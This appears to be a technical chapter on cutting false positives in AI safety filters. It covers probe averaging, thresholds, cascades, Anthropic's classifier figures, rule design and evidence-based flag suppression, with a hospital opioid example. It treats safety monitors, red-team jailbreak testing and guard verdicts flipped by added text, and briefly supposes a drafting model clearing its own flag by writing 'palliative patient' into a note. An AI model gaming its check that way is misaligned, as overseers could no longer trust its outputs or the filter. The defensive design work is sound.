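Suppose the filter flags a passage when the average score of its last 16 tokens is above zero. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +12, the average is (15 × −4 + 12) / 16 = −3, so the isolated error causes no flag. If all 16 tokens score +2, the average is +2 and the filter flags the passage. In use, Anthropic instead takes a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

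Averaging token scores can hide a very short violation. If four tokens score +6 and the other twelve score −4, the average is −1.5. Averaging suits harms that take a paragraph to explain, such as instructions for making a weapon. It would be a bad choice for the hospital's opioid filter, because a dangerous dose may take up only a few tokens. Anthropic also found that the probe performed worse when the window was much longer or shorter than about 16 tokens.

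The probe's training makes confident false alarms especially costly. Anthropic labels each exchange as harmful or harmless as a whole, but the probe has to give a score at every token. The training procedure adds up the errors at all positions, with these weights:

loss = Σ wₜ × errorₜ, where wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at token t, the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s, and errorₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction (binary cross-entropy). The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. In a harmless text with 99 positions at −4 and one at +3, the high position gets about 92% of the weight, compared with 1% if all positions were weighted equally. Training therefore mainly lowers the score that would have caused the false flag.

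The weights also help with harmful texts that begin harmlessly. An ordinary loss penalizes the probe for giving the harmless beginning a low score, because the whole exchange is labeled "harmful". This raises scores for similar beginnings in acceptable texts. With Anthropic's weights, low-scoring positions in a harmful text add very little to the loss, so the probe can give low scores until the harm appears with little penalty.

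Anthropic tested these changes with every version set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Averaging and the weighted loss each reduced the share of harmful exchanges that got past the probe, and using both worked best. An operator could instead raise the threshold, giving up some of this gain in recall to reduce false flags.

The choice of average matters more for much longer texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

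| How the probe combined its scores | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest point of a running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest-scoring individual tokens | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt nearly eliminated false flags, but only because the probe flagged almost nothing, including harmful prompts. The 82.1% false-positive rate was the worst among several probes that relied on individual tokens; the best of them flagged 1.85% of harmless prompts. The probes also differed in other ways, so the method of combining scores doesn't explain all of the differences in their results. Another probe, trained on long prompts, flagged 1.17% of the harmless ones and missed 1.34% of the harmful ones, but training cost 22 times as much.

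### Setting the threshold from a budget

The operator should set the threshold according to how many false flags users or reviewers can tolerate. Suppose the hospital's model writes 20,000 acceptable drafts a day and its pharmacists have time to deal with ten false flags a day. The filter can then flag at most 0.05% of acceptable drafts. The operator scores 100,000 acceptable drafts and places the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores, then runs the filter on known violations to measure recall at that threshold.

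If recall is too low, the hospital needs a better detector or more pharmacists, because lowering the threshold would catch more violations but produce more flags than the current pharmacists can review.

The operator should confirm the rate on a fresh sample of similar size. Five flags in only 10,000 drafts would leave a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.12%, too wide to show whether the filter meets the budget.

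A single limit on false flags across all traffic can leave specialists with most of them. For its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic set three limits: an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a rate of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench. It tested combinations of thresholds for the prompt and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. None of the limits covered graduate-level chemistry, such as the questions in GPQA. Adding a 5% limit for GPQA would have required either a better classifier or a higher threshold that let more attacks through.

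Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of all the error rates. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. With one test set of each kind, a threshold change that raised the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts by one percentage point would be worthwhile only if it lowered the missed-attack rate by more than ten points.

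These weights reflect the rarity of attacks, but they also favor ordinary users over security specialists. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of the harmless security questions, and missed 8.58% of short attacks. They considered occasional false flags on security questions acceptable, but someone who asks such questions all day might disagree. An operator who uses weights should therefore still set a maximum rate of false flags for each important group.

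Changing the model can reduce false positives but increase missed attacks, much as moving the threshold can. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter, it flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions and missed 8.58% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.71% of the questions but missed 16.01% of the attacks. Pro would look like the better filter if only false positives were compared.

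### Cascades

A cascade lets an operator use an accurate but compute-intensive classifier without running it on everything. A first stage that takes less compute checks every output and passes the suspicious ones to the second stage, which decides whether to raise a flag. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also uses a two-stage check.

Suppose the first stage marks 10% of acceptable outputs as suspicious and the second clears 99% of those. The final false-positive rate is:

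0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the first stage catches 98% of violations, the second catches 95%, and their errors are independent, the recall of the cascade is:

0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, or about 93%

In a million outputs with 100 violations, the first stage alone would flag about 100,000 acceptable outputs and catch 98 violations. The cascade would flag about 1,000 acceptable outputs and catch 93 violations. It would therefore avoid about 99,000 false flags but miss about five more violations.

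Assuming independence has little effect on the recall estimate in this example. The cascade would miss 7% of violations if the two stages never missed the same one, and 5% if the second stage missed everything that the first did, so recall must be between 93% and 95%.

False flags are more sensitive to overlapping errors. Suppose the second stage cleared 99% of acceptable outputs when the operator tested it on ordinary traffic. The acceptable outputs it receives in the cascade are harder to classify, because the first stage has already marked them as suspicious. In the worst case, the first stage passes on every acceptable output that the second stage would wrongly flag. The second stage then clears only 90% of the acceptable outputs it receives, and the final false-positive rate is 1%, ten times the intended rate. The operator should therefore test the second stage on acceptable outputs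 that the first stage has marked as suspicious.

The first stage should have a low threshold, because a violation it misses never reaches the second stage. In the cascade that Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Each first-stage check used about a third as much computing as a second-stage check, so the cascade used about 43% of the computing needed to run the second stage on everything.

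That cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, almost the same as the single exchange classifier's 0.038%. Its main benefit was reducing compute by a factor of 5.4, and much of that reduction came from a newer model and more efficient software. A cascade should produce far fewer false flags than its lightweight first stage would alone, but it may not produce fewer than a good classifier that checks everything.

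Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds. Their probe cleared prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and passed the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the error bars were wide. But a harmless prompt that the probe confidently flags never reaches the language model, so the mistake isn't corrected. An operator whose main concern is false flags should set the upper threshold very high, or send every suspicious prompt to the language model.

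### Anthropic's production figures

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a cascade with a probe as its first stage. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier checks it too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores a harmless answer +3 and the classifier scores it −5, the final score is −0.6. With a threshold of zero, the answer isn't flagged, so the classifier has prevented a false flag. It could prevent a correct flag in the same way when only the probe recognizes a violation.

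Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Anthropic found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. It measured this on attempts to obtain harmful answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about mistakes on harmless text.

Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. In shadow mode, a filter checks real traffic but doesn't block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The combined score therefore cleared about 99% of the traffic the probe had flagged.

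The paper compares four systems. To measure what they missed, Anthropic paid testers to look for serious vulnerabilities, meaning methods of getting detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
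| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system refused more traffic than the earlier exchange classifier and two-stage cascade, but it was much cheaper to run. It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, although one discovery is too few to show that it was safer.

The 0.073% for the older design is easy to confuse with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, because both describe separate prompt and output classifiers. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations when chemical-weapons classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0.073% is the share of production traffic that a later build, with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused in the first week after deployment.

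*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than that of the rebuilt older design. The paper compares this rate with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the drop look nearly eightfold. The rebuilt design is the better baseline because the same team built it for this comparison, though the measurements still cover different models and periods.

All these figures count correct refusals as well as false positives. The 0.05% rate applies only to Claude Sonnet 4.5, not to later models such as Claude Fable 5, whose flags have drawn public complaints. Scientists may also face a higher rate, because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did in an earlier test with Claude Sonnet 4.

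## Choosing between fixed rules and judgement in context

A better detector won't prevent false positives when the rule itself covers acceptable outputs. Whoever writes the policy has to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to the person or model checking each case.

### Why rules catch the wrong cases

Legal scholars have studied this choice for decades. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, which summarizes the account in his book *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalization with a purpose behind it. The purpose of a minimum driving age of 16 is to keep irresponsible people from driving, but the rule also keeps some responsible 15-year-olds from driving and lets some reckless adults drive. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fit badly in a case that nobody imagined.

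In Schauer's account, people follow a rule only if they apply it even where it doesn't serve its purpose. A waiter who sees a "No dogs allowed" sign follows the rule if they turn away a well-behaved guide dog, but uses it as a rule of thumb if they admit the dog because it will cause no trouble. The waiter could also decide case by case, counting the value of having a firm rule as one consideration. Schauer regards these approaches as points on a continuum.

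Lawyers call an instruction that leaves the details open a "standard". Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket only drivers going faster than 55 miles an hour with one who must "ensure safe driving". The hospital's 100 mg opioid limit is a rule, whereas "Flag any draft that could endanger the patient" would be a standard.

Making a rule absolute can distort the error counts. If the hospital's policy allowed no exceptions to the limit, flags like the one on the cancer patient's note would no longer count as false. The measured false-positive rate would then fall even though the filter flagged the same drafts as before. An operator with absolute rules should therefore also count flags that follow the rule but don't serve its purpose.

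Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create than standards, because someone has to decide their content in advance. They usually take less work to apply, because a standard leaves someone to work out what it requires in each case. Rules are therefore more attractive when similar cases come up often.

Suppose a detailed opioid rule costs the hospital $12,000 to write and test, but applying it costs two cents less per draft than having a language model judge the draft by a general standard. At 20,000 drafts a day, the rule pays for itself in 30 days. If the rule also produces one more false flag per 1,000 drafts than the standard does, and each false flag costs $10 of a pharmacist's time, the saving falls to one cent per draft and the rule takes 60 days to pay for itself. With one extra false flag per 500 drafts, the saving falls to zero and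 the rule never pays for itself.

Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out in advance what it requires. The same could be true of a model. The hospital can put the 100 mg limit and its exceptions in the drafting model's instructions, which should reduce the number of drafts that break the rule. An instruction not to endanger the patient gives the model less specific guidance.

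Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content. A filter with 50 exceptions still applies a rule if the operator wrote all 50 in advance.

### How the two approaches compare in a filter

| | Fixed rule | Judgment in context |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same input gives the same result | Wording or irrelevant text can change the result |
| Cost per check | Usually very low | A language model has to read the policy and the case |
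| Ease of audit | A reviewer can trace the flag to a condition | The model's explanation may not be the real cause |
| Unusual cases | Wrong if the author didn't anticipate them | The model may recognize an unlisted justification |
| Openness to persuasion | Arguments have no effect, but rewording may evade the rule | A false explanation may change the verdict |

A fixed rule can be consistently wrong, but because it repeats the same mistake, its false flags are easier to find and fix as a group. A model that clears nine harmless palliative-care notes and flags the tenth is right more often than a rule that flags all ten, but the operator may struggle to find out why it flagged that one.

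Fixed rules still require some judgment. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a debate about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that such a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by uncertain ones. Lon Fuller argued that a rule's wording alone can never determine the outcome. The hospital would face the same difficulty if it limited its rule to doses that a draft recommends. "Start 150 mg a day" is clearly a recommendation, but "could consider 150 mg if pain persists" is less clear. A fixed check could handle the first kind of sentence and pass the second to a model or a pharmacist.

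### An exception that the filter couldn't apply

Adding an exception to a policy reduces false flags only if the filter can recognize the cases the exception covers. A well-known example involves a filter on people's posts, not model outputs. It appears in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a January 2021 ruling by the Oversight Board, which independently reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram.

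In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier detected the post, and Facebook's automated system removed it. The classifier was right about the nudity, but the company's policy explicitly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. The system failed to recognize the words "breast cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image.

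The user appealed, but Facebook had said that not every appeal would receive human review. The company restored the post in early December, after the board selected the case. By then, the October awareness campaign that the post belonged to was over. The written policy was also a problem. Facebook told the user that the post had violated Instagram's guidelines, which listed some health-related exceptions but not this one, so a reviewer who checked the flag against those guidelines alone might have upheld it.

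The board recommended better detection of text in images, a right of appeal to a human, and regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that the company introduced better detection of breast cancer context in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change contributed to Instagram sending 2,500 more items to human reviewers instead of removing them. Some of those items may have been real violations, so the figure isn't a count of false positives avoided.

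Meta declined the recommendation on human appeals after assessing whether it was feasible. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) concerns a later removal under the same policy, and Meta again corrected the removal only after the board raised it. An operator can look for this kind of failure before launch by writing test cases for every exception, in every language users write in, and checking that the filter clears them.

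### Splitting a broad rule into factual checks

A filter can often apply a broad rule more reliably by breaking it into smaller questions. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARDEN, a system that does this for images. Before GUARDEN checks any images, a language model splits the written rule into short statements about an object's condition or a relation between two objects, and joins them with AND, OR and NOT. A verifier model scores each proposed split and suggests corrections until the score stops improving.

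Separate tools find the relevant objects in an image, read any text and estimate depth. Ordinary code then combines their outputs, so no model has to classify the whole image as "hateful" or "dangerous".

One of Kim and colleagues' examples shows how an exception fits into this structure. Until 2022, the British advertising code prohibited gambling ads that appealed more to children than to adults. The revised code prohibits any strong appeal to children, with an exception for advertisers who have taken steps to mitigate it. GUARDEN turned the new rule into this test:

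violation = (character OR text OR whole ad appeals strongly to children) AND NOT mitigating steps taken

An online casino's ad with a cartoon mascot passed under the old rule and failed under the new one, and both results matched the actual rulings. Kim and colleagues made the change without retraining a detector. But deciding whether a mascot appeals strongly to children still takes judgment, so splitting the rule only narrowed the question left to the model.

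To measure how often a model applies rules too broadly, Kim and colleagues paired 434 images with each of 16 rules from Meta's content policy. They counted how often each method reported a violation of a rule that didn't apply to the image. A model given the full text of the rule did so in 12.1% of cases, compared with 2.0% for GUARDEN using the same model.

| Rule | Full text of the rule | GUARDEN |
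|---|---|---|
| Dangerous organizations | 52.8% | 7.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 40.1% | 3.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 33.9% | 0.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 27.7% | 6.1% |
| All 16 rules | 12.1% | 2.0% |

The rate rose slightly for one rule, on violent and graphic content, but it was already low. GUARDEN still made many mistakes on images containing hate symbols, wrongly reporting a violation of the dangerous organizations rule 29.2% of the time, down from 91.7%.

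All 434 images violated at least one rule, so this experiment measured how often each method cited the wrong rule, not how often it flagged acceptable images. Kim and colleagues' main test did include acceptable images, but its evidence for fewer false flags is weaker. If the recall and F1 scores on Meta's rules come from the same pooled counts, they imply that roughly two-thirds of the violations each method reported were correct. GUARDEN's clear advantage in that test was its recall of 70.0%, compared with 16.5% for the other method.

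Splitting helped most with complicated rules. The model with the full text had an F1 score of 53.9 on the simplest third of Meta's rules but only 6.5 on the most complex third. GUARDEN's score fell much less, from 79.1 to 68.1. But GUARDEN takes 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image, so an operator with heavy traffic might use it only as the second stage of a cascade.

The hospital could split its opioid rule in the same way:

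flag = draft recommends the dose AND dose is above 100 mg AND NOT established palliative treatment

Suppose each of these three checks is wrong 2% of the time. The note about the woman who used to take 200 mg fails only the first condition, so one error is enough to flag it, and the chance of a false flag is about 2%. A note that she used to take 50 mg fails two conditions, so the filter flags it only if both checks are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 0.04%. Drafts that fail only one condition are therefore much more likely to be falsely flagged, and the test set should include such drafts for every condition.

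Adding conditions also reduces recall. The filter flags a real violation only if all three checks are right, which happens about 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98).

### Combining elements in a model's activations

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, apply similar logic to the activations of the model that they monitor. They trained a small classifier to recognize 23 elements of a model's behavior, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. Rules then combine these elements. For example, the rule on racist content is:

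violation = creating content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threat OR hate speech)

An essay about an ethnic group's history might contain the first two elements, but it shouldn't trigger the rule without a threat or hate speech. When Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier on whole categories of misuse instead, it flagged an average of 7% of harmless conversations on related subjects, while GAVEL's average rounded to zero.

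GAVEL did less well on conversations from outside the experiment. It flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations from UltraChat and 0.8% from DialogueSum, both public collections. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the conversations in the main test, which may have made that test easier.

GAVEL's time window could also cause false flags. In the experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation, so an element counted wherever it appeared. The rule for tax scams requires only a threat and a discussion of taxation. Someone who asked about a tax return and later asked for a threatening line for a novel could trigger the rule. A shorter window would reduce this risk, but it might miss scams that develop slowly.

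A logical rule can also be too broad. GAVEL's rule against election propaganda is "creating content AND electoral politics", which would also cover a neutral guide to voting. An operator would have to add an element such as deception or advocacy to exclude such guides.

GAVEL increased the time needed to generate each token by less than 1%. Its elements also worked across languages, unlike the text recognition in the breast cancer case. Trained only on English examples, it caught at least 86% of violations in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested and flagged no more than 2% of harmless conversations. But the operator needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

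Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, after telling GPT-4 what to look for in each category. The two did about equally well on unaltered conversations. When the researchers diluted the harmful material with harmless chat, GPT-4 detected only 12% of conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those with election propaganda, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap may be different for current ones, but an operator who relies on a model's judgment should run the same test.

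### Guard models that read a policy

Like Claude Code's filter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's reasoning guard read the operator's policy each time they check something, so the operator can make an exception by adding a sentence to the policy.

This approach depends on how well a model can follow a long policy whose rules affect one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies averaging about 20 rules each. A model's answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation violated.

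The test has three levels. At the lowest, the model can judge each rule independently, but some rules share the conversation's topic without applying to it. The middle level adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditional rules that can impose further requirements. The highest level uses a policy rewritten with invented concepts, so the model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

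In one example, a chatbot advises a user on publishing a named person's social media posts. A rule requires the chatbot to explain that this is general information and not legal advice, and it doesn't. The policy waives this rule because the user has a deadline and an editor pressing for the work. But the exception requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The chatbot doesn't do this either, so it violates the exception instead. Another rule requires written consent because the user described the work as research and asked about location data.

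GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models tested, but it found the exact set of violations in only 54.0% of cases at the lowest level. That share fell to 35.3% with exceptions and conditional rules, and to 12.9% with invented concepts.

Exact matching is a strict measure. If a policy has 20 rules and errors are independent, those scores correspond to judging each rule correctly roughly 97%, 95% and 90% of the time. Even at 95%, the model would make one mistake per conversation on average. Some of these mistakes would be missed violations and others false flags, and the exact-match scores don't separate them.

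*SafePyramid* also found that models did better when the policy had a more structured layout. An operator could also use a policy-reading model only to answer individual questions, then let code apply the exceptions, as GUARDEN does. The model would decide whether the user has a deadline, for example, and the code would determine which rule takes priority.

### When more context makes the verdict worse

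Many exceptions depend on facts outside the output, but giving the filter everything in the record is risky because irrelevant text can change its verdict. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*, using three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models instructed to act as guards.

The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions and added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each, chosen by a search engine for their relevance. They also had eight models answer the questions. They then compared each guard's verdict with and without the passages. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed:

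flip rate = cases where the two verdicts differ / all cases

| What the guard checked | Average flip rate | Range across guards | Flips that replaced a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 10.9% | 3% to 24% | 72% |
| Answer to the question | 8.4% | 5% to 15% | 64% (of 150 checked by hand) |

A single passage caused most of the effect. When gpt-oss-20b checked answers, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Irrelevant text also changed verdicts. With five randomly chosen passages, the flip rate for answers fell by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five guards.

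Since the questions were harmful, most of these flips led to missed violations, not false flags. She and colleagues found that verdicts on harmless questions flipped too, but the rates in the table shouldn't be used to predict how many false flags extra context will cause. The passages were also deliberately irrelevant to safety, whereas the cancer patient's chart contains the fact that justifies his dose. The experiment is a good reason to choose context carefully, but it doesn't show that a filter would work better without the chart.

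For the hospital's filter, that means supplying only the parts of the chart that an exception mentions, such as the diagnosis, recent doses and current orders. The operator can then add unrelated pages to the same cases and measure how often the filter's decision changes, which requires no labels. If the unrelated pages caused the filter to flag even another 0.1% of the hospital's 20,000 acceptable drafts, the pharmacists would get 20 more false flags a day, twice what they can handle.

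Telling the guard to ignore the passages may not help much. She et al. tried instructions that took account of the added context, and also had the gpt-oss models reason for longer, but both brought only marginal improvements.

### Deciding how to treat each rule

An operator can make this decision one rule at a time, starting with a sample of its flags. Suppose the hospital collects 200 flags on drafts that its pharmacists considered safe. Repairing the detector's handling of numbers would clear 20 of them, and limiting the rule to recommended doses would clear another 90. Of the remaining 90, 70 involve patients on established palliative treatment and 20 have nothing obvious in common. The hospital can then work through these steps:

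1. **Write down the rule's purpose.** Reviewers need it to recognize flags that match the rule's wording but prevent no harm.
2. **Keep the rule absolute if there are no legitimate cases, or if one missed violation would do more harm than all the false flags.** An order to inject vincristine, a cancer drug, into the spine belongs here, because the injection is almost always fatal and has no medical use.
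3. **List an exception if the same justification keeps recurring and the filter can check it.** The 70 palliative cases qualify if the filter can read the chart. If it can't, those drafts should go to a pharmacist until it can.
4. **Leave the rest to judgment if the cases vary and someone can correct a mistake in time.** The 20 miscellaneous drafts could go to a policy-reading model or straight to a pharmacist.
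5. **Review the judgments regularly.** If several of them rely on the same reason, it should become a listed exception.

An absolute rule should be narrow. Facebook defended its nudity rule partly as a way to prevent the spread of child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. The Oversight Board noted that separate policies already prohibited both, without the exceptions that apply to consensual adult nudity. It wanted Facebook to enforce those policies directly instead of applying the nudity rule too broadly, and to allow appeals even in those cases.

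The third step also requires reliable evidence, so the drafting model should not be able to clear its own draft by writing "palliative patient" into a note.

For the fourth step, the operator must decide whether a model may only withdraw flags or may also add them. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog despite the sign seems a smaller use of authority than extending the ban to bears and pigs, but says this depends on which mistakes one considers worse. In a hospital, wrongly clearing a dangerous dose is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. The hospital might therefore let the model add flags on its own but require a pharmacist to confirm any withdrawal, at least until tests show how often the model clears real violations.

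## Suppressing a flag on evidence in the record

Once an operator writes an exception, the filter needs a procedure for using evidence in the record to decide which flags to suppress. Most of the research on how well this works is about hospital software that checks prescriptions written by people. In that field, a flag is an "alert", and a clinician who dismisses one "overrides" it.

### The procedure

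Candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure, can each raise the level of potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. A filter might therefore flag every draft that continues both drugs. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, give this pair as an example of a warning that is correct in general but irrelevant to a patient whose potassium is normal. An exception for such patients would work in five steps:

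1. The draft continues both drugs, so the rule matches and the filter raises a flag.
2. The filter looks up the exceptions listed for this rule. There is one, for patients whose potassium is normal on the combination.
3. It fetches the evidence that the exception names, which is the latest potassium result and the dates when the patient started each drug. It doesn't read the rest of the chart.
4. It tests whether the result concerns this patient, is current, and actually meets the exception.
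5. It withdraws the flag if the result passes all three tests and keeps it otherwise. Either way, it logs the rule, the exception, the evidence and the outcome of each test.

The time limit and potassium range below are illustrative.

| Test | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient | The patient number on the result matches the draft | The result belongs to someone with the same name |
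| Current | The sample is less than seven days old, and the patient was already taking both drugs | The sample dates from before the patient started the second drug |
| Meets the exception | 4.4 mmol/L, within a normal range of 3.5 to 5.0 | 5.6 mmol/L |

The hospital's opioid exception would apply the same tests to the diagnosis, recent doses and current orders. For a coding agent, the first test might check that a user's permission to delete a branch covers this branch and not another in the same repository.

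Sometimes a record contains all the relevant facts but doesn't connect them. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, wrote exceptions for eight pairs of interacting drugs. One exception depended on whether a doctor was using epinephrine for skin, dental or plastic surgery. They couldn't program it, because their database listed a patient's drugs and conditions without linking each drug to the condition it was for.

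The procedure amounts to this rule:

flag stands = rule matches AND NOT (at least one exception proved)

The filter treats an exception as proved only when it finds the named evidence and that evidence passes every test. It checks the record only after a rule has matched, so it reads far fewer charts than a filter that checks the record for every output.

### When evidence is missing

If the patient has no recent potassium result, the filter can't determine whether the exception applies, and the flag must stand. Otherwise, the filter would clear flags most readily for the patients about whom the hospital knows least. A failure in the laboratory's computer system would also clear every flag that depends on a laboratory result, and anyone able to withhold a result could clear a flag.

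This is easy to program incorrectly. In SQL, a condition such as "NOT potassium_normal" is neither true nor false if the value is missing, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. A query that uses this condition to select drafts to flag would therefore silently skip every patient without a potassium result. Writing "potassium_normal IS NOT TRUE" includes those patients in databases that support the syntax.

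A filter can also show the reviewer what information is missing. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prescription checker that reports an "information gap" when it lacks a fact it needs. If a drug requires a lower dose in patients with kidney disease and the chart contains no kidney test, the checker reports the missing test instead of guessing. A pharmacist who sees the note "no potassium result since March 3" on a flag knows to order a potassium test.

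Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a commercial filter, describes a related setting for when the language model that checks messages times out or returns an error. The operator can choose to "fail open", which lets the message through, or "fail closed", which treats the error as a match. Failing open may be reasonable for a minor rule when no check has taken place. In suppression, however, the rule has matched by the time a lookup fails, so there is already a reason for concern.

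### Other ways to clear the same flag

An operator could also clear the potassium flags by raising the detector's threshold, switching off the rule or exempting certain users, but none of these involves checking the patient's potassium level.

Suppressing a flag on evidence in the record allows it to return as soon as a new potassium result is too high. Raising the threshold clears only the flags with the lowest scores, and it can't separate safe patients from unsafe ones here because the detector assigns a near-certain score to any draft that names both drugs. Switching off the rule clears the flags on patients whose potassium is dangerously high. Exempting a heart specialist who usually monitors patients carefully also clears the flag on any patient whose test the specialist forgot.

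Suppression also leaves a log entry that someone can check later. Cisco's *Suppressions*, part of the documentation for the DefenseClaw filter, describes another option, which is to delete certain text before a language model checks the rest. This can prevent false flags caused by system labels such as "admin". But if the deleted text was part of a real violation, there may be no flag to log or review, so deletion should be limited to text that can't matter to the rule.

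### Calculating whether suppression is worthwhile

Suppose a rule raises 1,000 flags and 100 are correct, so its precision is 10%. That is realistic for drug alerts. According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only about one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

Suppose also that evidence for an exception is present for 70% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. Those 5% might concern patients whose potassium was normal last week but has risen since.

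| | False flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Suppressed | 630 | 5 | |
| Still standing | 270 | 95 | 26% |

The filter loses one in twenty of the violations it used to flag, so if its recall was 90%, it is now 85.5%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flag is correct even though the evidence for the exception is present:

q = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.635 ≈ 0.8%

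This matches the table, where 5 of the 635 suppressed flags were correct. To decide whether that is acceptable, let M be the cost of missing a violation and F the cost of a false flag. Withdrawing a flag of this kind has an average cost of q × M, and keeping it has an average cost of (1 − q) × F. Suppression is therefore worthwhile if:

q × M < (1 − q) × F, or M / F < (1 − q) / q = 126

So a miss must cost less than 126 times as much as a false flag. The same limit comes from multiplying two ratios:

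(900 / 100) × (70% / 5%) = 9 × 14 = 126

There are nine false flags for every correct one, and the evidence is 14 times as common among the false flags. Multiplying these ratios gives a limit of 126. If the operator repairs the detector and the number of false flags drops from 900 to 300, the first ratio falls to 3 and the limit to 42. An exception that was worthwhile when the operator wrote it can therefore stop being worthwhile after other improvements.

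The 5% is the hardest figure to estimate, because correct flags are scarce. If it comes from 5 cases in a sample of 100 correct flags, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2.2% to 11.2%. The limit could then range from about 56 to 290, even if the other figures are exact.

If each false flag costs the hospital $10 of a pharmacist's time, suppression is worthwhile only if the average miss costs less than $1,260. Most missed violations may do no harm, because a nurse notices the problem or the patient's potassium stays normal. If one miss in 100 leads to harm that the hospital values at $100,000, the average cost is $1,000, and suppression is barely worthwhile. At one in 50, the average is $2,000, and the hospital should remove the exception.

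Requiring stricter evidence may be better. If the filter accepted potassium results only from the last three days, instead of the last seven, the share of flags with evidence might fall to 60% for false flags and 0.5% for correct ones. The filter would then suppress 540 false flags and, on average, half a correct one, which raises the limit to 1,080. Precision would be about 22%, compared with 26% under the seven-day rule, so an operator who looked only at precision would choose the seven-day rule.

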